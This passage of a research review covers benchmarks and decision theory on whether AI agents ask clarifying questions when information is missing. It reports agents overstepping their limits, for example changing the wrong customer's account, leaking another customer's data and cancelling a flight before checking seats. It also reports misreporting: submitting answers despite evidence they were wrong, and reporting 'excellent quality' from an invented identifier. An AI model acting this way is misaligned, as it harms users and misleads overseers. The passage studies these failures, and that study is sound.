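The researchers then tested whether a hidden record could cause harm in tau-bench, where an agent looks up a customer's account by name and zip code. The lookup returns only the first match. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code but a different street address to 87 tasks. Thirteen earlier agents handled the requests, with another language model playing the customer. The table shows the results when the simulated customer knew their street address and would give it if asked.

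| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer matches | – | – | 66% |
| Returns the first match, which is the other customer | 26% | 92% | 12% |
| Returns every match | 4% | 30% | 55% |
| Returns every match, with part of the address hidden | 1% | 8% | 65% |
| Returns an account only after the street matches | 0% | 0% | 67% |

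When the first-match lookup returned the other customer, agents nearly always read that profile and assumed it belonged to the person they were talking to. In about a quarter of conversations, they then changed something in the wrong account. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol made such changes in 18 of 80 conversations, although both always investigated a second record when a search's match count showed there was one. The same lookup caused no wrong changes when the right customer came first in the database, so the agents' success depended on the order of the records.

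Listing every match prevented most wrong changes but created a privacy problem, because agents read both profiles and often repeated details from the wrong one. Hiding part of the address reduced this, but agents then asked customers to choose between the two addresses, and named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where they could have.

The street check avoids both problems. When two customers match, the lookup returns a request for a street address instead of an account. The agent asks the customer, and the lookup returns an account only if the address matches. The zeros in the last row follow from this design as long as the customer is truthful and knows the address, so the more informative result is that the check didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. But anyone who knows a customer's address could pass the check, so a real service would still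 need to verify who is asking. The experiment doesn't show whether the same agents would have done as well with a complete list and an instruction to ask for the street.

### What belongs to the tools

If an agent can't see the records that would reveal a divergence, it can discover the divergence only by asking or by using a better tool. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools to find out how often they omit such evidence. Of the tools that connect agents to real services and limit how many results they return, about 40% gave no sign that more records existed. In most of these cases, the service had provided a sign and the tool had dropped it. The immediate danger is smaller than that figure suggests, because nearly all of these tools return at least ten records and would show both customers if two matched. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first match.

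Tools can also hide a false presupposition. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a user asking an agent about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent invented an identifier for the station, and the search found no records under it. The agent took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that quality was excellent. Strawson's distinction matters in practice here because "this station had no failures" and "there is no such station" call for different responses. A tool that rejected unknown identifiers would have exposed the mistake. In a controlled test with similar tools, the model invented 43% of the identifiers it used.

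*LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use computers, has tools that accept guessed values and return plausible success messages, so that evaluators can see an agent's wrong assumption in its record of actions. In ordinary use, a tool that does this hides the assumption from the overseer.

Even the best tool can only show that two reservations match. The user knows which one they meant, so the agent has to ask a question whose answer tells the two apart. In the retail test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. None of those changes followed an answer that singled out the account, and ten followed a reply that fitted either customer.

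## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Where the look-or-ask standard is too strict, an agent could estimate how much it would gain from an answer and ask only if the gain outweighs the burden on the overseer. Decision theorists worked out this calculation in the 1960s, and researchers have since built several question-asking systems around it. The calculation's main weakness is that it relies on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

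### What an answer is worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing an action. If $\theta$ is what the overseer means, $a$ is an action and $U(a,\theta)$ is what the action is worth, then

$$\text{EVPI}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Bigl[\max_a U(a,\theta)\Bigr]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[U(a,\theta)\bigr].$$

In the first term, the agent learns $\theta$ and then picks the best action. In the second, it has to pick an action without knowing $\theta$.

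Suppose the shop's overseer tells the agent to delete the old test database, and two databases could fit. Deleting the right one is worth 10, deleting the wrong one costs 200, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking costs 1. Let $p$ be the chance that the overseer means the less likely database. If the agent deletes the likelier one without asking, it gains $10(1-p)-200p=10-210p$ on average. If it knew which one the overseer meant, it would always gain 10. For $p$ up to one half, therefore,

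$$\text{EVPI}=10-\max(10-210p,\;0).$$

| Chance of the other reading | Average result of deleting without asking | Best choice without asking | Value of the answer | Value minus the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.79 | Delete | 0.21 | −0.79 |
| 1% | 7.90 | Delete | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| 5% | −0.50 | Do nothing | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | −95 | Do nothing | 10 | 9 |

The agent should ask whenever $p$ is above 1 in 210, or about 0.5%. If it asked only when it was less than 95% confident, it would be free to delete without asking when $p$ is 1%, even though the question is worth asking at that point. The answer is worth no more when $p$ is 50% than when it is 5%, although the agent is much less certain at 50%, because in both cases it would do nothing without an answer.

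Whether the agent should ask also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the overseer could restore a wrongly deleted database at a cost of 5, the answer would be worth only 0.75 at a 5% chance of error, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

### The agent's own estimate

Suppose the agent estimates a 0.1% chance that the other reading is correct. It then values the answer at 0.21. Asking would reduce its payoff by more than that, so it deletes the database without asking. If the true chance is 5%, acting without asking yields −0.5 on average and asking yields 9. The agent therefore loses an average of 9.5 per task by not asking, even though its calculation was correct given its estimate.

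An agent that hasn't thought of the other reading gives it no probability, so it values the question at zero, however much damage a mistake would do. The agent that confused the shop's two servers is in this position. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) describes a similar case, in which someone is overconfident of a profit because the possibility of fraud has never occurred to them. Reasoning more carefully about the possibilities they know of wouldn't correct their overconfidence.

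*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that information never lowers the expected value of a decision if the agent can choose from the same actions before and after the answer. This is because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. However, the proof averages over the answers the agent expects, so an agent with false beliefs can still greatly underestimate what a question is worth.

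*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of missing facts without relying on the agent's own model. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Optimization software calculates how much worse a plan could turn out without each fact. In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. A note that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 changes the best plan, but a similar note about vehicle 2 doesn't.

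The agents were poor at telling which facts mattered. Before their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the matching facts that didn't. On the larger tasks, the difference disappeared. This suggests that an agent's sense of which answers are valuable is not very reliable, at least in complicated problems.

Tang and colleagues use minimax regret, which needs no estimate of $p$. It is the most by which the safest choice could fall short of the best one. Deleting the wrong database falls 210 short of deleting the right one, while doing nothing falls only 10 short. Doing nothing is therefore the safest choice, and by this measure the answer to a clarifying question is worth 10, however unlikely the other reading seems. But someone has to list the possible facts first, as was done for the benchmark. An agent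 that applied the measure to everything it could imagine would ask far too many questions.

### Ranking questions by their likely answers

An early system borrowed its questions from other people. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used 77,097 posts from three technical help forums on StackExchange, each with a clarifying question and its answer. For a new post $p$, their system finds the ten most similar posts and collects the questions that people asked about them. It then scores each question $q$ by

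$$\text{EVPI}(q\mid p)=\sum_{a}P(a\mid p,q)\,U(p+a),$$

where $P$ is the probability of answer $a$ and $U$ is a neural network's estimate of how complete the post would be with that answer added. (This formula leaves out the subtraction, which doesn't affect the ranking.) For a post about an Ubuntu problem, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" should score well. Asking whether the user has one exact version should score badly, because the answer would probably be an uninformative "no".

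Two experts from a group of ten judged each of 500 posts, choosing among ten candidate questions that always included the one someone had actually asked. At least one expert considered the system's top choice best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar network that didn't average over possible answers. When the question actually asked was excluded, the neural models did about as well as each other.

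Borrowing questions helps answer the objection because the system can ask about a possibility it wouldn't have generated by itself. If other teams' agents had often confused a test server with a live one, the candidates would include a question about servers. But the system only ranks questions and doesn't decide whether any of them is worth asking. Making a post more complete also doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of deleting the wrong thing.

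### Splitting the possible solutions

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the model produce possible solutions before it chooses a question. It writes several candidate questions and works out how each solution would answer them. If a share $p_k$ of the solutions would give answer $k$, the question's score is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is highest when the answers divide the solutions into equal groups. For a yes-or-no question, that means half on each side.

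The method deliberately treats all solutions as equally likely, whatever probabilities the model assigns them. In a guessing game with 15 target animals, the model listed 20 possible animals each round and chose among five questions. It did significantly better when it weighted the 20 animals equally than when it used its own probabilities. Equal weights would also help the overconfident database agent. A question that separates two databases scores 1 bit of information if they are weighted equally, but only about 0.01 bits if the agent assigns the second a probability of 0.1%.

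Weighting the solutions equally doesn't help if the right one is missing from the list. Asking the model for a "diverse and representative" set raised Kobalczyk and colleagues' measure of diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten animals. In a second experiment, on programming tasks, the method also chose better questions than simply prompting the model for one. This advantage was smaller for more capable models, and all the models tested are now old.

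The score also doesn't account for the stakes, so a question about which of two colors to use gets the same score as one about which of two databases to delete. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared questions chosen to reduce uncertainty with questions chosen to improve the final answer, on ambiguous factual queries. Much of the extra certainty from the first approach didn't improve the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and the loosest limits on message length, the first approach used 9.1 questions per query and scored 0.54 for correctness, while the second used 5.6 and scored 0.55.

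### KnowNo and its guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that corrects a model's confidence using cases where the right answer is known. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a confidence score.

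KnowNo then keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows:

1. Engineers collect calibration cases, typically 400, and label the correct option in each.
2. They record the score the model gave to the correct option.
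3. They set the threshold so that the correct option reached it in slightly more than a chosen share of cases, $1-\epsilon$.

If a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the set of remaining options $C$ contains the correct option $y$ with probability

$$P(y\in C)\geq 1-\epsilon.$$

The model's scores don't have to be accurate. Suppose the database agent scores the other reading at 0.1%, but the correct option scored 0.1% or lower in 8% of the calibration cases. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the threshold would be 0.1% or lower, so the other reading would stay in the set and the agent would ask. The fifth option similarly protects against readings the model failed to list, because the calibration cases show how the model scores that option when it is correct.

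In a kitchen test with a target success rate of 85%, a robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method that relied directly on the model's scores needed help in 81% of trials to do as well. When sorting toy food over several steps, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials to reach a target of only 75%. A weaker model can therefore still meet its target by asking more often, but people may not tolerate so many questions.

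Some errors can't be caught at any confidence threshold. Ren and colleagues also tried measuring confidence by running the model with 20 different prompts and counting how often it chose each option. In some cases it never chose the correct option, so that option scored zero.

The guarantee applies only on average and doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. If the database agent acted every time and failed in 15% of tasks, its average result would be −21.5. A low overall error rate can also hide failures in rare, dangerous tasks. In the Anthropic data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent could get every irreversible call wrong and still have an error rate below 5%.

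New cases must also resemble the calibration cases, which is hard to ensure for an agent that gets a different task every hour. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that the guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. A method calibrated to include the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when the model saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer. On questions where the model had low confidence, the rate fell from 87% to 47%. An agent calibrated while working alone could have the same problem when it works with other agents.

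*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) makes conformal prediction more reliable by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This requires enough examples of the new kind of request to estimate how they differ from the calibration cases, and an overseer's first unusual request would not provide enough.

### Calculating the value of each question

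Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the full decision calculation to language models. The model assigns a probability to each possibility on a list, which gives its current belief $b$. For each candidate question, it imagines the possible answers $y$ and estimates a new belief $b_y$ after each. If $V(b)$ is the expected result of the best action under belief $b$ and $c$ is the cost of a question, then

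$$\text{NetVoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)-c.$$

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its belief and repeats the calculation. It acts when no question has a positive net value.

With this calculation, the number of questions depends on the stakes. In a medical example, a correct diagnosis earned 10 points and each question deducted 0.05. After nine questions, the model was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. An agent that stopped at 90% would have given that answer, but the agent using the calculation continued and found the correct one after 13 questions. In an animal guessing game where a correct answer earned 1 point, the agent stopped after eight questions, when the model was 55% confident.

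Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and medical games, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
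|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When questions carried the largest penalty, the agent would have done better by asking nothing. Since it asks only when it expects to gain, it had probably overestimated the value of the answers. Errors in the model's beliefs can therefore lead to too many questions as well as too few. The models' probabilities were also less accurate in the medical diagnosis game, where mistakes mattered more, than in the animal game.

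In the guessing games, the agent receives a list of 100 animals or 15 diseases that always includes the right answer. The results show that the calculation works well when the possibilities are known, but they don't address the hardest part of the objection, which is what happens when an agent hasn't thought of the right one.

### Partial remedies

An agent can look for different ways to interpret a request before it estimates any probabilities. REVOIR, a system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has a language model propose several things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. It then calculates whether to ask or act. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences on simulated household tasks. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Without the examples,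 REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

REVOIR's proposals come from the same model that may have missed the problem, and they cover different things the user could want, not different facts about the world. It might notice that "clear" has two meanings, but an agent that trusts an old settings file has no reason to propose that someone has swapped the servers. A list of possibilities from outside the model can help. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, calculates uncertainty over the settings a tool accepts. If the deletion tool has a setting for which server to use, the agent has to consider both servers even if it had no doubt.

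An agent can also reserve some probability for possibilities it can't name. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models someone who knows that their beliefs may be incomplete and who assigns a weight and a value to the unforeseeable. If the database agent reserved 1% for an unknown reading that would cause a loss of 200, an answer that ruled it out would be worth 2.1, and the agent would ask. Choosing the 1% is difficult because the agent can't tell from its list of possibilities how incomplete the list is.

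Designers can avoid relying on that estimate by requiring the agent to ask a question before every irreversible action. Asking loses 0.79 when the true chance of error is 0.1% and gains 9.5 when it is 5%. The rule is worthwhile if the true chance is 5% in more than about 1 in 13 of the cases where the agent is confident. The designers should decide which commands the rule covers, because an agent that wrongly thinks backups survive would treat a deletion as reversible. The question also has to describe what the agent will delete, not just repeat the instruction.

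Designers could replace the agent's estimate with an error rate measured from past tasks. If the agent had been wrong in 3% of the tasks where it put the chance of error at 0.1%, it should use 3%, which makes the answer worth 6.3. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 210, and so that the agent can safely not ask, designers would need about 630 similar tasks in a row without a mistake. Such records also omit any mistake that nobody noticed, and they share KnowNo's weakness if the next task is unlike the earlier ones.

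### What a question costs the overseer

The cost of 1 in the database example stands for everything the overseer loses by answering. Reading and writing take time, so REVOIR applies no penalty to messages within a word limit and a growing penalty to longer ones. Delay can add much more to the cost. If the cost is 5 because the overseer is asleep and the task has to wait, the agent should ask only when the chance of error is above 2.4%. If the cost is above 10, asking is never worthwhile, and the agent should do nothing when the risk of acting is too high.

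People also stop reading questions that come too often, as they do with approval requests. Dong and colleagues warn that frequent questions can erode trust, but they charge the same amount for the first question and the twentieth. Suppose the agent asks whether the overseer means the likelier database, and the overseer says yes without reading in a share $h$ of cases. At a 5% chance of error, the value of asking falls from 10 to

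$$10-10.5h.$$

Each increase of one percentage point in $h$ reduces the value by about 0.1. If a trivial question raises $h$ by one point and the agent later asks 50 important questions, the trivial one reduces their total value by about 5 points, several times the harm it appears to do. A rule that requires questions before irreversible actions should therefore cover few actions.

An agent can ask fewer questions by acting and letting the overseer correct the result. REVOIR includes this option in its calculation. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers, even counting each correction as a question. Acting first is sensible only when the overseer can undo the action.

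Corrections from real people may also be less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 planning sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact the agent needed to fix it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. People often said only that the plan was wrong, so the agent still had to find out why.

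## Whether agents notice missing information and ask

An agent has to notice that it doesn't know something before it can estimate what an answer is worth. Researchers measure whether agents notice by taking tasks that agents can already solve, removing some of the information, and counting how many of the gaps the agents ask about. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 tasks and 1,131 planted gaps.

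### How HiL-Bench works

Half of the tasks are to fix or extend real software, and half are to answer a question by querying a database. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task. Of these gaps, 42% are missing information, as in a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't give a time limit. Another 36% are ambiguities, as in a request for "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22% are contradictions, as in a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

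The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns the missing detail if the question targets one. For any other question, including one that is too broad, it returns "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, this model recognized 91% of the valid questions, so an agent may sometimes have to rephrase a good one.

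The main measure of asking is Ask-F1, which is the $F_1$ score used in the tests for hidden disagreements, applied to an agent's questions. Here, precision is the share of questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of planted gaps the agent resolves by asking.

If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its score is

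$$\frac{2\times 0.08\times 0.80}{0.08+0.80}\approx 14.5\%.$$

A simple average of the two figures would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look reasonable. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

Ask-F1 gives a useless question and a missed gap equal weight. In a task with four gaps, an agent that finds all four with eight questions scores 67%, and so does an agent that finds only two with two questions. The first agent wastes some of the overseer's time, but the second has to guess about the other two gaps, which is much worse before an irreversible action.

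### Gaps that appear as the work proceeds

An agent can see many of the gaps only after it has started work. It may have to open the database, for instance, to discover that seven columns could hold a school's "overall" rating. Elfeki and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task and access to the simulated human, but not to the database or its documentation. Its recall fell from 63% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the description.

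An overseer who answers questions only at the start, or who approves a plan and leaves, would therefore hear about few of the gaps. Some commercial agents encourage this kind of oversight. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found that agents rarely used the built-in tools for asking questions. Some of the products strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

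### Results in early 2026 and since

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs, first when it was given all the missing details and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Coding, full information | Coding, must ask | Recall, database / coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% | 15% / 26% |
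| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% | 23% / 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% | 60% / 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% | 62% / 36% |

Elfeki and colleagues suggest that coding agents did worse because they know enough about ordinary engineering practice to fill in almost any missing detail with a plausible default. Database tasks depend more on a particular organization's definitions, and an agent can more easily notice when one is missing.

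The low pass rates partly reflect the way the test is built, since an agent needs every missing detail to solve a task. If Claude found each of four gaps with a probability of 62%, independently of the others, it would find all four in about 15% of runs and would do so at least once in three runs

$$1-(1-0.62^4)^3\approx 38\%$$

of the time. That is exactly its score on the database tasks, although the match is partly luck. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4-Pro, which solved 17%, so its successful questions must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

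It is hard to say how far these agents fall short of people. Elfeki and colleagues write that an experienced engineer would ask before guessing, but they did not test any engineers. Scores with full information are a poor substitute for a human baseline, because a person given the same incomplete request might also miss some gaps.

Newer models do much better. Scale AI, which made HiL-Bench, keeps a public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On December 5, 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 was first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 38.3% and GPT-5.3 Codex 4.3%. These appear to be pass rates over three runs. By the rough calculation above, a score of 80% means finding about four gaps in five on each run.

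Progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5's 39.7%, and GPT-6 Astra then doubled Sol's score. The ranking is best for comparing models with each other, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 24% at launch. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers of recent models could have trained on them. Meta has a stake in the result because it invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, according to Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team*. But Anthropic's and xAI's models score nearly as high as Meta's, so the improvement doesn't depend on one company.

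These models still do much worse when information is missing. In Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which gives complete instructions, but scores 57.0% on HiL-Bench, which leaves out needed information. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different software to run the model and half of HiL-Bench consists of database tasks, but a gap of 42 percentage points is too large for weak programming to explain.

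### Why ordinary benchmarks reward a lucky guess

Most benchmarks for agents supply complete instructions and check only the final result. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail gets the same score as one that asked. If nobody is there to reply, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, while an agent whose guess has a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average. Training agents on such tests therefore rewards guessing even when the guess will probably be wrong.

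Counting only the best of several runs makes this worse. An agent that chose at random between the online shop's two test databases would have an 87.5% chance of picking the right one at least once in three runs, even though it would delete the wrong one in half of its runs on average.

HiL-Bench avoids rewarding guesses by making the missing information nearly impossible to guess correctly. Annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. The researchers kept a task only if agents without access to the simulated human solved it at most 5% of the time. Success is therefore good evidence that the agent asked. But the benchmark excludes gaps with only two or three plausible answers, such as which of two servers is live, where an agent is more likely to risk a guess.

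### Other ways to hide information and score the agent

Other tests withhold different information from the agent. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces software bug reports with vague summaries. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deletes parts of the instructions for office and coding work, and *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes web-search questions ambiguous or false. In all three, a language model plays the user and is given the missing details.

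*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can show whether an agent stops. They can't show whether it can use an answer, because nobody replies to the agent in either test.

| Benchmark | What the researchers changed | Who answers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Three to five details that an agent can't guess | A model that answers only questions aimed at a gap | A correct solution; Ask-F1 scores the questions |
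| Ambig-SWE | Most of the detail in a bug report | A model with the full report | A repair that passes the software's tests |
| LHAW | One or two parts of the goal, limits, inputs or context | A model that knows the deleted parts | The original task's own checks |
| DiscoBench | The detail that singles out one answer, at one to three steps of a search | A model that gives out a prepared clue | The correct final answer |
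| AgentAbstain | One thing in the instruction, tools or data, so that acting becomes wrong | Nobody | Acting in the original version, and holding back and saying so in the changed one |
| AM-Bench | The goal, the context or the restrictions, made vague or removed | Nobody | Finishing the original task without breaking its restrictions |

In the tests where someone answers the agent's questions, asking usually helps but rarely makes up for all the missing information. On one set of tasks in LHAW, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with complete instructions, 47% with parts deleted, and 78% with parts deleted but questions allowed. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of the performance it had with full bug reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached about 54% of its own, even though the researchers had instructed both to ask.

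AgentAbstain also penalizes agents that hold back for no reason. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one respect. In one pair, the user asks for a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document. In the changed version, the document's own data list its version as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act can't score above 25% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. All the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

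Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so an agent that always assumes something is missing has an advantage there. It would do badly on AgentAbstain.

### Failing to notice

Agents that miss a gap often fill it with an assumption and continue. In one HiL-Bench task, the user wanted to find mentorship badges, but GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task on average, while a typical task had nearly four gaps, so about half would have remained even if each question had resolved one. Giving these models someone to ask barely changed their pattern of errors, which suggests that they rarely recognized a reason to ask.

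Whether an agent notices missing information seems to depend on whether the gap hinders its work. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues ran five models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and manages what it reads). When the researchers removed the goal, agents completed only 14% of the tasks. When they removed the restrictions, agents completed 77.5%, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke at least one of the missing restrictions every time, so their rate of full success was 0%.

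That zero is harsh, because an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has mentioned and that it cannot discover, but the same situation can realistically arise in oversight. An overseer who thinks deletions don't affect the backups has no reason to forbid deleting backups, and the agent can finish the job without hitting an obstacle. Huang and colleagues' estimates imply that agents asked a question in only about 4% of the runs without restrictions.

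Vague wording can be harder to notice than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a file's name with "the file" often led agents to make a confident and wrong assumption, while deleting the reference could prompt them to ask. Similarly, agents in DiscoBench's searches were often better at noticing a false statement, which conflicts with what they find, than a description that fits several people or things. When several fit, the first match looks like a good answer. The instruction to clear "the old test database" has the same problem, because the phrase could fit more than one database.

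### Noticing and carrying on

Some agents can recognize that a request is incomplete but don't ask about it. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete bug reports from incomplete ones with 89% accuracy when the researchers encouraged it to ask where necessary. Without that encouragement, none of the models asked questions, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to require them to ask in order to measure how much the answers helped.

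Elfeki and colleagues found more direct evidence in the records of failed runs. One type of failure in their study covers agents that pursue the wrong objective or invent information. When Claude Opus 4.6 had nobody to ask, in 45% of its database failures of this type it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, or after concluding that the task was impossible. When the simulated human was available, the rate was still 40%, but this is only 8 of 20 failures, and another language model classified them.

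In their reservation tests, Zhao and colleagues found the same behavior in earlier agents. Many mentioned the second matching record in their reasoning and then cancelled a reservation without asking.

The DiscoBench results are more ambiguous. Tao and colleagues compared three ways agents dealt with an unclear step in a search. The table shows how often agents got past the step, averaged over nine models.

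| What the agent did | Passed the step |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Tao and colleagues think the agents in the last row had doubts but failed to ask, since an agent that keeps searching has often already seen several candidates. That is plausible, but agents may also search longer on harder steps, which would also lower their success rate. The advantage of asking is much clearer, since every model's success rate was at least 29 percentage points higher when it asked than when it guessed early.

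An agent can also raise a problem too late. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. It cancelled the flight before checking for seats, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem when the traveler already had no flight. An evaluator who read only the agent's last message might have counted the report as appropriate caution, so AgentAbstain also checks the log to see whether the agent had already acted. A better agent would have looked for a seat before cancelling, when asking the traveler could still have helped.

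### Asking and not using the answer

Asking a good question helps little if the agent ignores the answer. Records of runs in Ambig-SWE show that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files it needed to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files anyway. It solved 40% of the issues for which it had obtained file locations and 48% of the others. The lower rate alone doesn't prove that it wasted the answers, because it may have asked about harder issues.

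Pu and colleagues used a language model to check every LHAW run that included a question for such mistakes. It judged that agents misinterpreted the user's reply in 8% to 30% of these runs, depending on the model, and failed to use the information properly in 7% to 15%. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of both problems. It also asked the most questions, often several at once, which may have made the replies harder to interpret.

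Results from DiscoBench suggest that noticing ambiguity more often won't be enough for agents to answer correctly. When Tao and colleagues warned agents that questions might be ambiguous, the average $F_1$ score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45% to 65%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 49% to 69% at detection, yet its final accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Accuracy lagged behind detection partly because the tasks are long, and an agent that clears up one ambiguity can still fail at the next step.

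Asking well is also a separate skill from asking often. In DiscoBench, Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, and about 95% of them were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as many, but its questions led to progress much less often.

### Instructions and harnesses that make agents ask

The simplest way to get agents to ask more questions is to tell them to. Trinh and colleagues gave agents detailed guidance on when and how to ask, along with strong warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Codex, running GPT-5.5, then asked 4.7 questions on average, up from 0.5, and solved 53% of the tasks, up from 7%.

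Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with the best guidance the researchers found. The original instructions let it skip a question if it thought the answer was somewhere in the code, and it seems to have used this as a reason not to ask. Removing that exception had more effect than strong language. The same change did little for Codex, so developers would need to test their instructions on each product.

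These gains probably overstate how useful such instructions would be in practice. A warning that the agent will fail unless it asks is true of every HiL-Bench task, but on a task with nothing missing, the warning would only produce unnecessary questions.

The harness can change how often an agent asks, even when nobody adds instructions. In AM-Bench, the same five models asked in 27% of runs on average with a harness called NullClaw, but in 9% to 11% with the other three. An overseer who switches products therefore can't assume that the agent will ask as often as before, even if the underlying model is the same.

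Agents also ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. In 300 LHAW runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt said that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described the user as a busy executive. Each question produced a larger gain in the executive condition, but the total gain fell from 26 to 17 percentage points. An overseer who tells an agent not to bother them may save time on minor details but also miss some important questions.

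### A separate detector

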